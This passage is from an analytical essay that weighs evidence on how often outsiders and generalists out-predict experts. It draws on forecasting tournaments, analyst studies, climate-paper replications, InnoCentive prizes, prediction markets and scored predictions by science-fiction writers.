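| **Careful** | a quarter | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Overreacts** | all | 159 | 13 | 1.7 |

The careful forecaster would need a tip of eight points to predict a boom, which almost never arrives. Only the overreactor predicts booms, so all 13 correct predictions are his. He has also raised 146 false alarms, and his typical error is twice the careful forecaster's, although their tips are equally good. Anyone who hears only that he predicted a boom will mistake his overreaction for insight.

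The worst forecaster in Denrell and Fang's data could in principle still have been useful to an investor. A boom follows 8 percent of his boom predictions, compared with 2.3 percent of all forecasts, so it would make sense to act on them for someone who could gain more than about 11 times as much from a real boom as he would lose on a false alarm. Average accuracy does not account for such differences in stakes. Denrell doubts that the predictions would be useful, and told his interviewer that people who rely heavily on someone with one big hit probably won't come out ahead.

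Denrell and Fang also ran two laboratory experiments, with similar results. People whose wild bets had paid off were on average the worst predictors, but others remembered them for their successes. Warwick Business School, where Denrell taught, reports that the wild predictions came from people who tolerated risk and did not mind differing from others. The experiments matter because the newspaper data are limited. The blog Daily Speculations complained that the data run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that the measure of success was new. Forecasts made a few months apart can all miss for the same reason, so three years of interest rates provide few independent tests. The size of the gap between 41.5 and 17.4 percent is therefore uncertain, though the mechanism behind it is plausible.

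### Analysts whose bold forecasts were better

Stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings, show the opposite pattern. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) sorts earnings forecasts into bold and herding ones. A bold forecast is above both the analyst's own previous forecast and the current consensus, or below both. If an analyst's previous forecast was $2.00 a share and the consensus is $2.10, a new forecast of $2.06 counts as herding because it lies between the two, while $2.12 or $1.95 is bold.

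The bold forecasts were more accurate. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a larger brokerage, and less likely if they covered many industries. Clement and Tse concluded that bold forecasts reflect more of an analyst's private information. An analyst who learns something new but keeps a forecast close to those of colleagues leaves some of that information out.

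The two groups differ in several ways that could explain the conflict, starting with the information they have. An analyst who follows a few companies in one industry can learn things about them that other analysts have missed. An economist who forecasts national inflation mostly uses the same public statistics as everyone else, and talking to one jeans maker adds little. In the invented example, a forecaster whose tips are typically off by only half a point should give each one four-fifths weight. She would predict about 13 booms in 1,000 forecasts and be right about 9 of them, with a typical error of less than half a point, which would make her both bolder and more accurate than the careful forecaster.

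The size of the departure also matters. Clement and Tse classify forecasts as bold by direction, so a forecast two cents above the consensus can count as bold. Denrell and Fang looked at forecasts of outcomes that were at least 20 percent away from the average. The same person may depart slightly from the consensus because of real knowledge and widely because of overconfidence.

Quick feedback probably helps analysts too, since they learn of their mistakes when companies report earnings every few months. But the economists also saw their results within months, so feedback alone cannot explain the difference. A poor analyst would not improve by becoming bolder, because the bold forecasts came disproportionately from analysts who were already good.

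Denrell says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill. Whether he is right depends on how many predictions failed. Imagine a profession with ten overreactors for each well-informed forecaster. Overreactors predict booms so often that a correct boom prediction picked at random is about 15 times as likely to come from an overreactor as from a well-informed forecaster. But the well-informed forecaster is right 72 percent of the time and an overreactor only 8 percent, so someone whose first two boom predictions both came true is about seven times as likely to be well informed as to be an overreactor.

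This makes the source of an outsider's disagreement important. Levitt's Covid forecasts relied on published death counts, which the epidemiologists also had. A patient who reports a side effect, or an engineer who has run the machine, may know something the specialists do not, which would make a moderate departure from their view more credible.

### Repeating the contrarians' climate research

Forecasts can be checked against what happens, but disputes about the causes of climate change take much longer to settle that way. *Learning from mistakes in climate research* (2016), by the climate scientist Rasmus Benestad and six colleagues, instead examines the methods of papers that reject the view that humans are causing global warming. Nuccitelli, one of the seven, writes in *Here’s what happens when you try to replicate climate contrarian papers* that they wanted to know why 2 or 3 percent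 of papers take this position.

They chose 38 contrarian papers that had attracted a lot of attention. Sustainable Brands reported that they first assumed each paper was right, then tried to refute it by repeating the work. The most common fault they found was cherry-picking, or leaving out data and context that did not suit the conclusion. ScienceAlert lists other faults, including unsuitable statistics, incomplete physics and false dichotomies, in which a paper treats two explanations as the only ones possible.

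Nuccitelli cites a 2011 paper by Ole Humlum and colleagues, which linked the climate to cycles of the Moon and the Sun, as an example of cherry-picking. Their model fitted the 4,000 years of temperatures they had used, but failed on the 6,000 years of earlier data they had discarded. He also notes that the contrarian papers contradict one another. Some attribute recent warming to the Sun, others to ocean cycles or the orbits of other planets. At most one of these can be the main cause, so most of the proposed alternatives must be wrong even if the consensus is wrong too.

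But the 38 papers are not a random sample, even of contrarian work, and the team did not examine mainstream papers in the same way. Benestad defended this choice by saying that flaws are harder to spot in mainstream papers, according to a news report reprinted in Western Heart's *Amusing* (2015), a post on a blog hostile to the study. They may be harder to spot because there are fewer of them, or because readers look less closely at a result they expect. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell which. Finding a serious flaw in 35 of the 38 dissenting papers would be strong evidence against dissenters if only a tenth of mainstream papers had one, but almost no evidence if nine-tenths did.

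The team also knew and disagreed with each paper's conclusion before checking it. Their critics had a stake too. In RealClimate (2015), Benestad wrote that the reviewer who had swayed an earlier journal against the manuscript was Ross McKitrick, an author of one of the papers under examination, who had apparently not declared this. A better design would draw papers at random from both sides and hide their conclusions from the people repeating the analysis.

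The study is still useful evidence about how prominent contrarian papers go wrong, but we cannot use it to estimate the share of disputes that contrarians win, because the team did not measure how disputes turned out. The case against the contrarian conclusions rests mainly on the evidence for human-caused warming, which does not depend on these 38 papers. Their authors were mostly publishing researchers, so the study concerns dissent within science more than attacks from outside it.

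### Newcomers with solutions to offer

Outsiders look better when a problem is still unsolved and the solution is easy to check. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solutions to scientific problems. Anyone can enter, and the companies judge the entries without knowing who sent them.

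Their data covered 166 problems from 26 firms, most of which the firms' own laboratories had tried and failed to solve. The prizes averaged about $30,000. The site had up to 80,000 registered solvers, of whom 993 submitted solutions. Firms accepted solutions to 49 of the problems, or 30 percent.

Jeppesen and Lakhani then surveyed the people who had submitted solutions and received 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. Solvers rated how far the problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Each extra point raised the odds of winning by 3.3 percent, after allowing for time spent, familiarity with similar problems and solvers' choice of which problems to attempt. The effect is small, and it was not statistically significant when people who had worked in teams were excluded. Women were also more likely to win, which Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute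 partly to women's exclusion from the scientific establishment, but only seven of the surveyed winners were women.

Some of the winners did have unexpected backgrounds. When a company's toxicologists could not explain a pathology, a protein crystallographer explained it using methods routine in her field. Another problem, about a food-grade polymer for delivering a substance, had four winners, who each took a different approach. They were an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, an industrial scientist and a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin.

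These solvers were highly educated, and 65 percent of those surveyed had doctorates. Most were also working close to their own fields. Their average rating was 2.9, which falls inside the field because the scale's midpoint marked its boundary. Almost three-quarters of the winners built on solutions that they or others had already developed. People who knew nothing relevant probably did not enter, so the results cannot show that greater distance always helps. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that it stops helping at some point and then does harm.

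Researchers can also enter another field permanently, or at least long enough to publish in it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to areas of biomedical research after a leading scientist died. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths triumph because their opponents die.

Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. A computer program grouped papers by topic into 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked. They compared these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

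| Papers in the subfield after the star's death | Change relative to comparison subfields |
|---|---|
| **By the star's former collaborators** | down 20.7% |
| **By scientists who had never worked with the star** | up 8.6% |
| **Non-collaborators' papers among the 1% most cited** | up 38% |
| **All papers** | up 5.2%, too uncertain to distinguish from no change |

The growth came mainly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its central questions but brought ideas from elsewhere, and their papers cited more recent research. Papers by non-collaborators increased by about 13 percent when the star was in the more highly cited half, and by 4 percent when the star was in the other half, though the second estimate is uncertain.

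The stars do not seem to have kept newcomers out by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a panel awarding government grants and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. If they are right, a lack of outside criticism does not prove that a field's ideas are sound, because critics may have decided that a challenge was not worth the trouble.

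Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the newcomers overturned what the star believed, although Planck's remark suggests they did. Later papers that built on the newcomers' work tended to cite the older research too. So the newcomers added to what the specialists knew, and the data include no count of verdicts they reversed. They were biomedical researchers at American medical schools or with government grants, which made them outsiders to a narrow topic but not to medicine. They wrote less in the subfields they had come from, so their total output did not rise.

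*The pivot penalty in research*, by Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), also covers the moves that went badly. It measured how far each of millions of papers and patents moved from the researchers' earlier work. For papers, it compared the journals they cited with those the researchers had cited before. The further researchers moved, the less influential the new work tended to be. Of the papers that stayed closest to earlier work, 7.4 percent were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2 percent of those that moved furthest. The penalty has grown over the past five decades, and it also applied to researchers who turned to Covid-19.

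An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version praised the data but thought the results might have other explanations, such as changes in what journals prefer to publish (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025). The reviewer also questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field. Citations are an imperfect measure too, because specialists may ignore a newcomer who is right.

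The penalty is easier to reconcile with the successes on InnoCentive given who took part. Fewer than 1,000 of up to 80,000 registered solvers submitted anything, and many of those who did already had most of a solution when they saw the problem. Scientists who change fields because of a shift in funding or a pandemic often have no such head start. Newcomers who enter a field because they recognise a problem they can solve may do well, even if the average newcomer does badly.

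### Ideas and verdicts

Outsiders can be a valuable source of ideas even if nearly all of them fail. InnoCentive problems attracted about ten submissions each on average, more than 1,600 in total, and firms gave awards to 75. More than 95 percent won nothing, yet the firms got solutions to 49 problems their own staff had failed to solve. If every submission had an independent 5 percent chance of success, ten of them would produce at least one solution 40 percent of the time. The firms lost little on the failed submissions beyond the time spent reading them.

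Someone who wants a verdict on a settled question, by contrast, cannot try ten answers and keep the one that works, because usually nobody can quickly tell which one that is. An outsider with a 5 percent chance of being right is therefore of little use to them.

This distinction fits the evidence, but none of these researchers tested it directly. They measured prizes, citations, forecasting errors and flaws in published papers, and did not ask untrained outsiders to judge settled questions whose answers later became known. Forecasting tournaments, in which superforecasters and specialists answer the same questions, come closer, although few superforecasters are contrarians. People who are good at finding new solutions may also be better than average at spotting a field's mistakes.

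An outsider can sometimes turn a verdict on the consensus into an idea that others can check. Companies on InnoCentive could judge a crystallographer's answer about toxicology because they had said in advance what a solution had to do. Critics of a scientific consensus can similarly name an experiment or measurement for which they and the specialists predict different results. Any hospital could test Semmelweis's handwashing, for example, by trying it and counting the deaths.

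## Experts and non-experts answering the same questions

The most direct way to compare experts and non-experts is to give them the same questions and score their answers once the outcomes are known. Researchers and American intelligence agencies have run such contests since the 1980s. The non-experts included specialists in other subjects, students, superforecasters, online workers and anyone who wanted to bet. None of them were selected for disagreeing with a consensus, and many of the questions had no consensus. The contests therefore measure how much specialist knowledge helps forecasters, which is only indirect evidence about *w*, the share of disputes a contrarian outsider wins.

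### Two decades of political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known contest and described it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s until 2003 he questioned 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. The questions included whether apartheid would end without violence and whether Canada would break up, according to Louis Menand's *New Yorker* review, which Scholar's Stage quotes in *The Limits of Expertise*.

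For each question, the experts rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. In *Expert Political judgment*, Jason Collins, who writes about behavioural economics, gives the example of economic growth below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent. This format probably explains why some accounts of the project mention about 28,000 predictions and others 82,361. Dividing 82,361 ratings by three gives about 27,450 answered questions, close to the smaller figure. The larger figure counts probability estimates, which are not separate tests because the ratings of two outcomes determine the third.

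Tetlock compared the experts with a forecaster who gives all three outcomes the same probability, whom he nicknamed the dart-throwing chimpanzee, and with statistical rules, some of which always predicted more of the same. He also had the experts answer questions outside their specialty and asked Berkeley undergraduates to make forecasts after reading short briefings.

Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than rules that predicted more of the same. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that more elaborate statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin. Specialists were not significantly more accurate in their own subjects than well-read people from other specialties. The undergraduates did clearly worse than the experts.

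Experts can know something and still score close to the chimpanzee. Suppose the outcome that two experts favour happens half the time, compared with a third by chance. One gives it 80 percent and the other 50 percent. The table shows their Brier scores, averaged over the three outcomes (lower is better).

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Favoured outcome happens | Another outcome happens | Average |
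|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chimpanzee** | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| **Confident expert** | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| **Cautious expert** | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The two experts are equally good at picking the most likely outcome, but the confident one scores worse than chance. Tetlock's experts were similarly overconfident. Events they called impossible happened about 15 percent of the time, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen.

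Tetlock also sorted the experts by how they thought. He called them hedgehogs if they explained most events with one big idea, and foxes if they drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. The foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own subjects. This comparison is the closest the project came to testing first-principles analysis, since hedgehogs also derive forecasts from a theory they trust. But the hedgehogs were experts, and many of their theories were standard in their fields.

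The results also count against Ballantyne's warning about trespassers, because eminent people did about as well outside their own field as the specialists there did. Politics may be an unusually easy subject for outsiders, though, because its specialists had so little skill themselves. Specialists have a larger advantage in some other subjects. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. The researchers also object that reviewers of the 2005 book exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

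### The questions Tetlock left out

The economist Bryan Caplan thought Tetlock's choice of questions was unfair to experts. Writing on Econlib (2005), he pointed to a rule in the book's appendix that questions should not seem dumb to participants. Experts tend to find a question dumb when everyone in their field knows the answer, so the rule removed the subjects they agree on. Caplan concluded that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, and that Tetlock had shown nothing about their core findings.

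In 2007 he also complained about the scoring on Econlib, calling the questions "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". The format helped the chimpanzee by offering three sensible answers. As Collins puts it, the chimpanzee could not predict growth of a million percent, whereas a person who knew no economics might if he had to come up with his own number.

An outsider's record on questions that divide specialists can be a poor guide to his chances against a consensus. Suppose a field has 1,000 yes-no questions. The specialists are divided on 100 of them and agree on the other 900, where they are wrong 18 times. A test like Tetlock's would use only the 100 open questions. On those, a well-read outsider may be as accurate as the average specialist, in which case he is right in half of their disagreements. But if he also rejects the agreed answer to 90 of the settled questions, he can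 be right on at most 18 of those, or a fifth.

Caplan did not test his explanation. The economist Robin Hanson commented on the 2005 post that he hoped someone would. The political scientist Paul Quirk agrees with Caplan that Tetlock undervalued experts. In *The trouble with experts*, he argues that experts have useful knowledge about many public policies, but that politicians seize on their most extreme opinions and overlook what experts agree on.

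### Superforecasters and intelligence analysts

Later contests also kept mostly to open questions. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a tournament in which five teams forecast world events. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10 and 90 percent. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Each year it named the top 2 percent of its volunteers superforecasters.

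Many people have since repeated that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts, who could read secret reports, by 30 percent. David Ignatius of the *Washington Post* published a version of it in November 2013. The usual source is a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and three colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts on 139 questions with those of the agencies' internal prediction market. In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a probability of about 70 percent.

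Goldstein and his colleagues did not test superforecasters separately. Leech and Yagudin (2022) explain in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* that the winning forecast came from a formula called All Surveys Logit, which combined volunteers' most recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records, and moved the result closer to 0 or 100 percent. The volunteers included thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin's review at first got this wrong. A reader pointed out the mistake, and a representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that no pool had consisted only of superforecasters.

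The volunteers' advantage also depended on how the researchers combined their forecasts.

| Good Judgment Project forecast | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| **All Surveys Logit** | 34.7% better |
| **The volunteers' own prediction market** | about the same |
| **Simple average of the volunteers** | notably worse |

Goldstein and his colleagues chose the formula after seeing the results, though several other formulas came within 2 percent of it. The analysts' forecasts came only from their prediction market, which seems to have had little trading, and such markets work poorly when few people trade. Nobody applied a similar formula to the analysts' forecasts. The comparison may therefore reflect a better formula more than better forecasters.

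It is also unclear how many of the analysts were experts on the questions they answered. One commenter on the review noted that a specialist in the Horn of Africa could have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Participants chose their own questions, and some may have used the market to take a break from their normal subject.

Two senior people at Good Judgment, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, replied that they had no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts, and acknowledged that their website had been imprecise. They stood by the figure of 34.7 percent for the project's best methods. They added that in the following year, a prediction market of superforecasters did about as well as All Surveys Logit on the same questions. Superforecasters would therefore plausibly have beaten the analysts' market, but this inference combines results from two different years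 and sets of questions. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler also said that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so he could hardly have relied on the final results.

Leech and Yagudin looked for other studies that compared experts with skilled generalists, and found surprisingly few. In some, the experts had aims besides accuracy, and others had too few experts to make a good pooled forecast. The best study found that forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It was an unpublished extension of work by Tara Kirk Sell and colleagues on disease outbreaks, and the forecasters did about 3 percent better.

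### Covid-19

The pandemic let researchers compare predictions by specialists, generalists and the public about the same disease. Gabriel Recchia and two colleagues at Cambridge ran a British survey in April 2020. They asked 140 experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to predict four quantities for the end of the year, including the number of deaths. Each person also gave a range they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the true answer.

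The experts were more accurate and better calibrated than the public, even the quarter who scored best on a numeracy test. But the experts' ranges contained the true answer for only 1.8 of the four quantities on average, when well-calibrated ranges would have contained about three. Like Levitt, the experts substantially underestimated the epidemic.

Generalist forecasters did much better than the public. Metaculus is a website where anyone can post probabilities and build up a record. People who compared its forecasts with the specialist surveys in spring 2020 found the specialists slightly ahead at first and the generalists ahead once more results had come in. By late April and May, the generalists were usually better at forecasting cases a week ahead. Better political predictions could not explain this, because a new government measure takes more than a week to show up in the case counts.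 The generalists must have made better estimates of how many people already had the virus, or of how testing would change.

These comparisons were informal and covered a small number of related questions, so they are weak evidence that generalists understood the epidemic better. The generalists could also read the specialists' models and surveys before answering, and they had practice in stating probabilities, which many epidemiologists lacked.

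### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, recruited 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast threats to humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. They discussed their forecasts and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores.

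Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the gap between an average student and one near the bottom of the class.

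Individual forecasters did not outperform a rule that assumed no change, or one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This pooled forecast was probably a little better than the no-change rule, but no better than the trend rule. The individual results do not support Leech and Yagudin, who had been 95 percent confident that top forecasters beat simple models. However, the rules' performance was partly luck, because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Neither rule can predict a break in a trend.

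If two groups make the same number of errors on yes-no questions, *o* − *e* = *d*(1 − 2*w*) is zero, so each group is right in half of their disputes. The tournament collected probabilities rather than yes-no answers, and equal scores on those do not guarantee an even split. Still, its results suggest that a superforecaster who disagreed with an expert on this kind of question was right about as often as the expert. The public would have done far worse, and most contrarians in the earlier sections did worse.

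An average over 38 questions can hide large differences between subjects. The experts did much better on progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| **Score on MATH**, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| **Score on MMLU**, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
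| **Score on QuALITY**, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| **Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025** | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups gave each of these results a probability below 50%, but the experts' probabilities were 2 to 4 times the superforecasters'. All four questions depended on how quickly language models improved, so they were not independent. If they had been, the full set of results would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. It is safer to treat the results as one or two surprises that the experts thought less unlikely, which is modest evidence that specialists have an advantage when a field changes fast.

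The experts might also have been more optimistic about technology in general. On green technology, the superforecasters were more accurate. Producing a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million. These were different experts from those who forecast AI, but in both subjects the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, and their higher expectations were more accurate only for AI.

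The two groups disagreed most about the questions that cannot yet be scored. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The institute found no relationship between how well people did on the 38 questions and which view they leaned towards. We therefore cannot use short-term records to decide whom to trust about the long-term risks. The institute can check again in 2030, when another batch of questions will have answers.

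### Predicting what researchers will find

Experiments make good test questions because the answers come quickly and nobody can look them up. In 2018 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope reported on a contest to predict the results of one. Nearly 10,000 online workers did a deliberately dull task, alternately pressing the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, under 18 different treatments. Some earned money for each hundred presses, some earned it for a charity, and others received only encouragement or a comparison with other people's scores.

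DellaVigna and Pope showed the results of three treatments to 208 academic experts in economics, psychology and related fields, and asked them to predict the results of the other 15. They also asked doctoral students, undergraduates, business students and online workers the same questions. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96 percent of the individual experts. Experts with higher academic rank or more citations were no more accurate than the others.

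As a group, the experts predicted the number of key presses better than the non-experts, but the non-experts were just as good at ranking the treatments from least to most effective. Someone choosing between two incentives mainly needs the ranking, so experts would add little. They would be more useful to someone working out whether an incentive is worth its cost, which depends on the size of the effect. The non-experts' success at ranking depended on the task being familiar. Almost anyone has some idea of what makes people work harder, but few people have a similar feel for how a virus spreads or how a molecule binds.

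Predicting whether published findings will replicate is a test closer to a real dispute with experts. When psychologists began to repeat well-known experiments, many did not give the same result. Before each round of repeats, other researchers predicted which findings would hold up, first in a survey and then by trading contracts that paid one token if a finding replicated, as *Predicting replicability* describes. If a price above 50 percent counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right for 76 of 104 findings, or 73 percent, according to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*. The surveys were right for 68 of 103, or 66 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

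In 2020, Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers gave a similar task to 233 people without a doctorate in psychology, using plain-language descriptions of 27 prominent social-science findings.

| Forecasters | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| **Researchers**, prediction markets | 73% |
| **Researchers**, surveys | 66% |
| **Laypeople** who also learned how strong the original evidence was | 67% |
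| **Laypeople** who saw only a description | 59% |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because the two groups judged different sets of findings and the researchers' figures pool many opinions on each finding, which usually improves accuracy. The laypeople still did better than chance, and even better when told how strong the evidence was.

A layperson who predicts that a published result will fail is contradicting at least the scientists who published it and the journal that accepted it. This is therefore one of the few tests here where untrained people could side against an accepted claim, and their doubts had some predictive value. But a single published finding is much weaker than a consensus, and many psychologists already had the same doubts. The laypeople were also asked which findings would fail, and people who instead attack findings they dislike may choose worse targets.

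Social scientists had less success forecasting changes in society at large. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023) ran two tournaments in which teams made monthly forecasts, for up to a year from May 2020, on subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. Eighty-six teams entered the first tournament and 120 the second. All received data on past trends.

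On average, the scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as the historical mean, or than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the American public. Teams did better if they had studied the subject they were forecasting, included people from several disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data. So special knowledge helped somewhat, unlike in Tetlock's study. Combining the public's answers may have cancelled many individual errors, and public mood was difficult to forecast in the year of the pandemic. But the scientists had chosen to enter, and their fields study these subjects every day.

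### A million market forecasts

The largest body of evidence on collective forecasts appeared in *PNAS* in October 2026. Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and three colleagues examined 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years and twelve subjects. People bet real money on Polymarket and Kalshi, and play money on Manifold. Their preprint was called *The knowability of the future*.

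The forecasts were well calibrated overall, and NEWSru.co.il (2026) reports that this was already true after the first quarter of a contract's life, when much of the relevant information was still missing. They became more accurate closer to the event, mainly because people got better at distinguishing what would happen from what would not. The platforms overestimated the chances of events involving war, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of events involving elections.

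Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, thought you "can't beat that". Nicholas Decker, another economics blogger, was less impressed. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, imagines a betting market that gives every sports team a 50 percent chance in every match. Half the teams win, so the market is perfectly calibrated, but its odds don't help anyone predict the winner. A market that gave one team a 100 percent chance in every match, and was wrong about 1 percent of the time, would be slightly worse calibrated but far more useful. Its Brier score would be 0.01, against 0.25 for the first market. Decker used the Brier score to compare the markets with other available forecasts, and the markets usually did better, except against sports bookmakers, whose odds are also set by betting.

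The *PNAS* study had no separate group of experts, so it cannot show whether the crowd beat them. Anyone can trade on these platforms, including specialists, and a trader can make money by copying a good expert forecast before others notice it. Good calibration also does not support a lone outsider who thinks the price is wrong. It suggests that betting against these prices at random gains nothing on average, though someone who knew that the prices tended to overstate the chances of war could have done better.

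Weather markets allow a direct comparison with professional forecasters. Every day, Kalshi's customers bet on the next day's highest temperature in several American cities. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) compared five years of their prices with public forecasts in seven cities. The prices were more accurate than the best public forecast, the National Blend of Models, in six of them. Across all seven cities, the prices' typical error was already about 10 percent smaller than that forecast's after the first hour of trading.

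The traders did not simply copy the official forecast, since between updates it moved four times as far towards their prices as their prices moved towards it. However, they could use any published meteorological model, and some may have been meteorologists. The result suggests that people rewarded for accuracy can improve on a field's official forecasts, as Yudkowsky's theory of incentives would predict. It does not show that people can beat meteorology by working out the weather for themselves.

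Markets and specialists also often agree too closely for a test to separate them. In June 2026, traders on Polymarket gave the year a 34 percent chance of being the hottest on record, and traders on Kalshi gave it 32 percent. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather put the chance at 28 percent, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. The year's temperature will reveal little about which forecast was best.

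Experts and traders disagreed more clearly about Bitcoin. At the same date, Polymarket's traders gave a 16 percent chance that a quantum computer would break its encryption by the end of 2027. Scott Aaronson, who specialises in quantum computing, thought that timescale was probably too optimistic. The traders also overreacted to a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May. They gave a 19 percent chance that the World Health Organization would declare a pandemic that year, then cut it to 5 percent within weeks. An infectious-disease researcher called the chance of a global outbreak "very, very low". Bill Hanage, an epidemiologist at Harvard, thought such prices partly reflected public anxiety.

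## Old predictions about technology and AI, scored

Few people in the forecasting contests reasoned from basic mechanisms and kept their conclusions when experts in the field disagreed. Writers about the future have long done this, and many of the dates they named have passed, so their books and interviews are the nearest thing to a record of first-principles outsiders. But nobody asked them a fixed set of questions, so graders have to decide what counts as a prediction, when it has come true and how hard it was to make, and graders have reached very different scores.

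### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* responds to sceptics who say that nobody can foresee technology decades ahead. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and believed that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history. He picked Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, because they are famous for their stories rather than for correct predictions. He commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions from their non-fiction only.

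Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three writers' published nonfiction, and extracted every prediction it could find. It graded each one as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Karnofsky then counted the predictions with horizons of at least 30 years.

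| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the ambiguous | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asimov** | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| **Clarke** | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| **Heinlein** | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a manned expedition in the works, and that people would read documents and books on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein's correct predictions were often safe ones, such as that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein poor, and called the three as a group mediocre but far from clueless.

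He admits there is no benchmark for a good score. Getting half right is excellent for surprising claims but poor for obvious ones, so Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5, where 1 was already generally known, 2 was the expert consensus, 3 was speculative but on trend, and 5 had no trend to go on. Among predictions rated 4 or 5, excluding ambiguous ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Together they got 25 of 62 right, or 40 percent.

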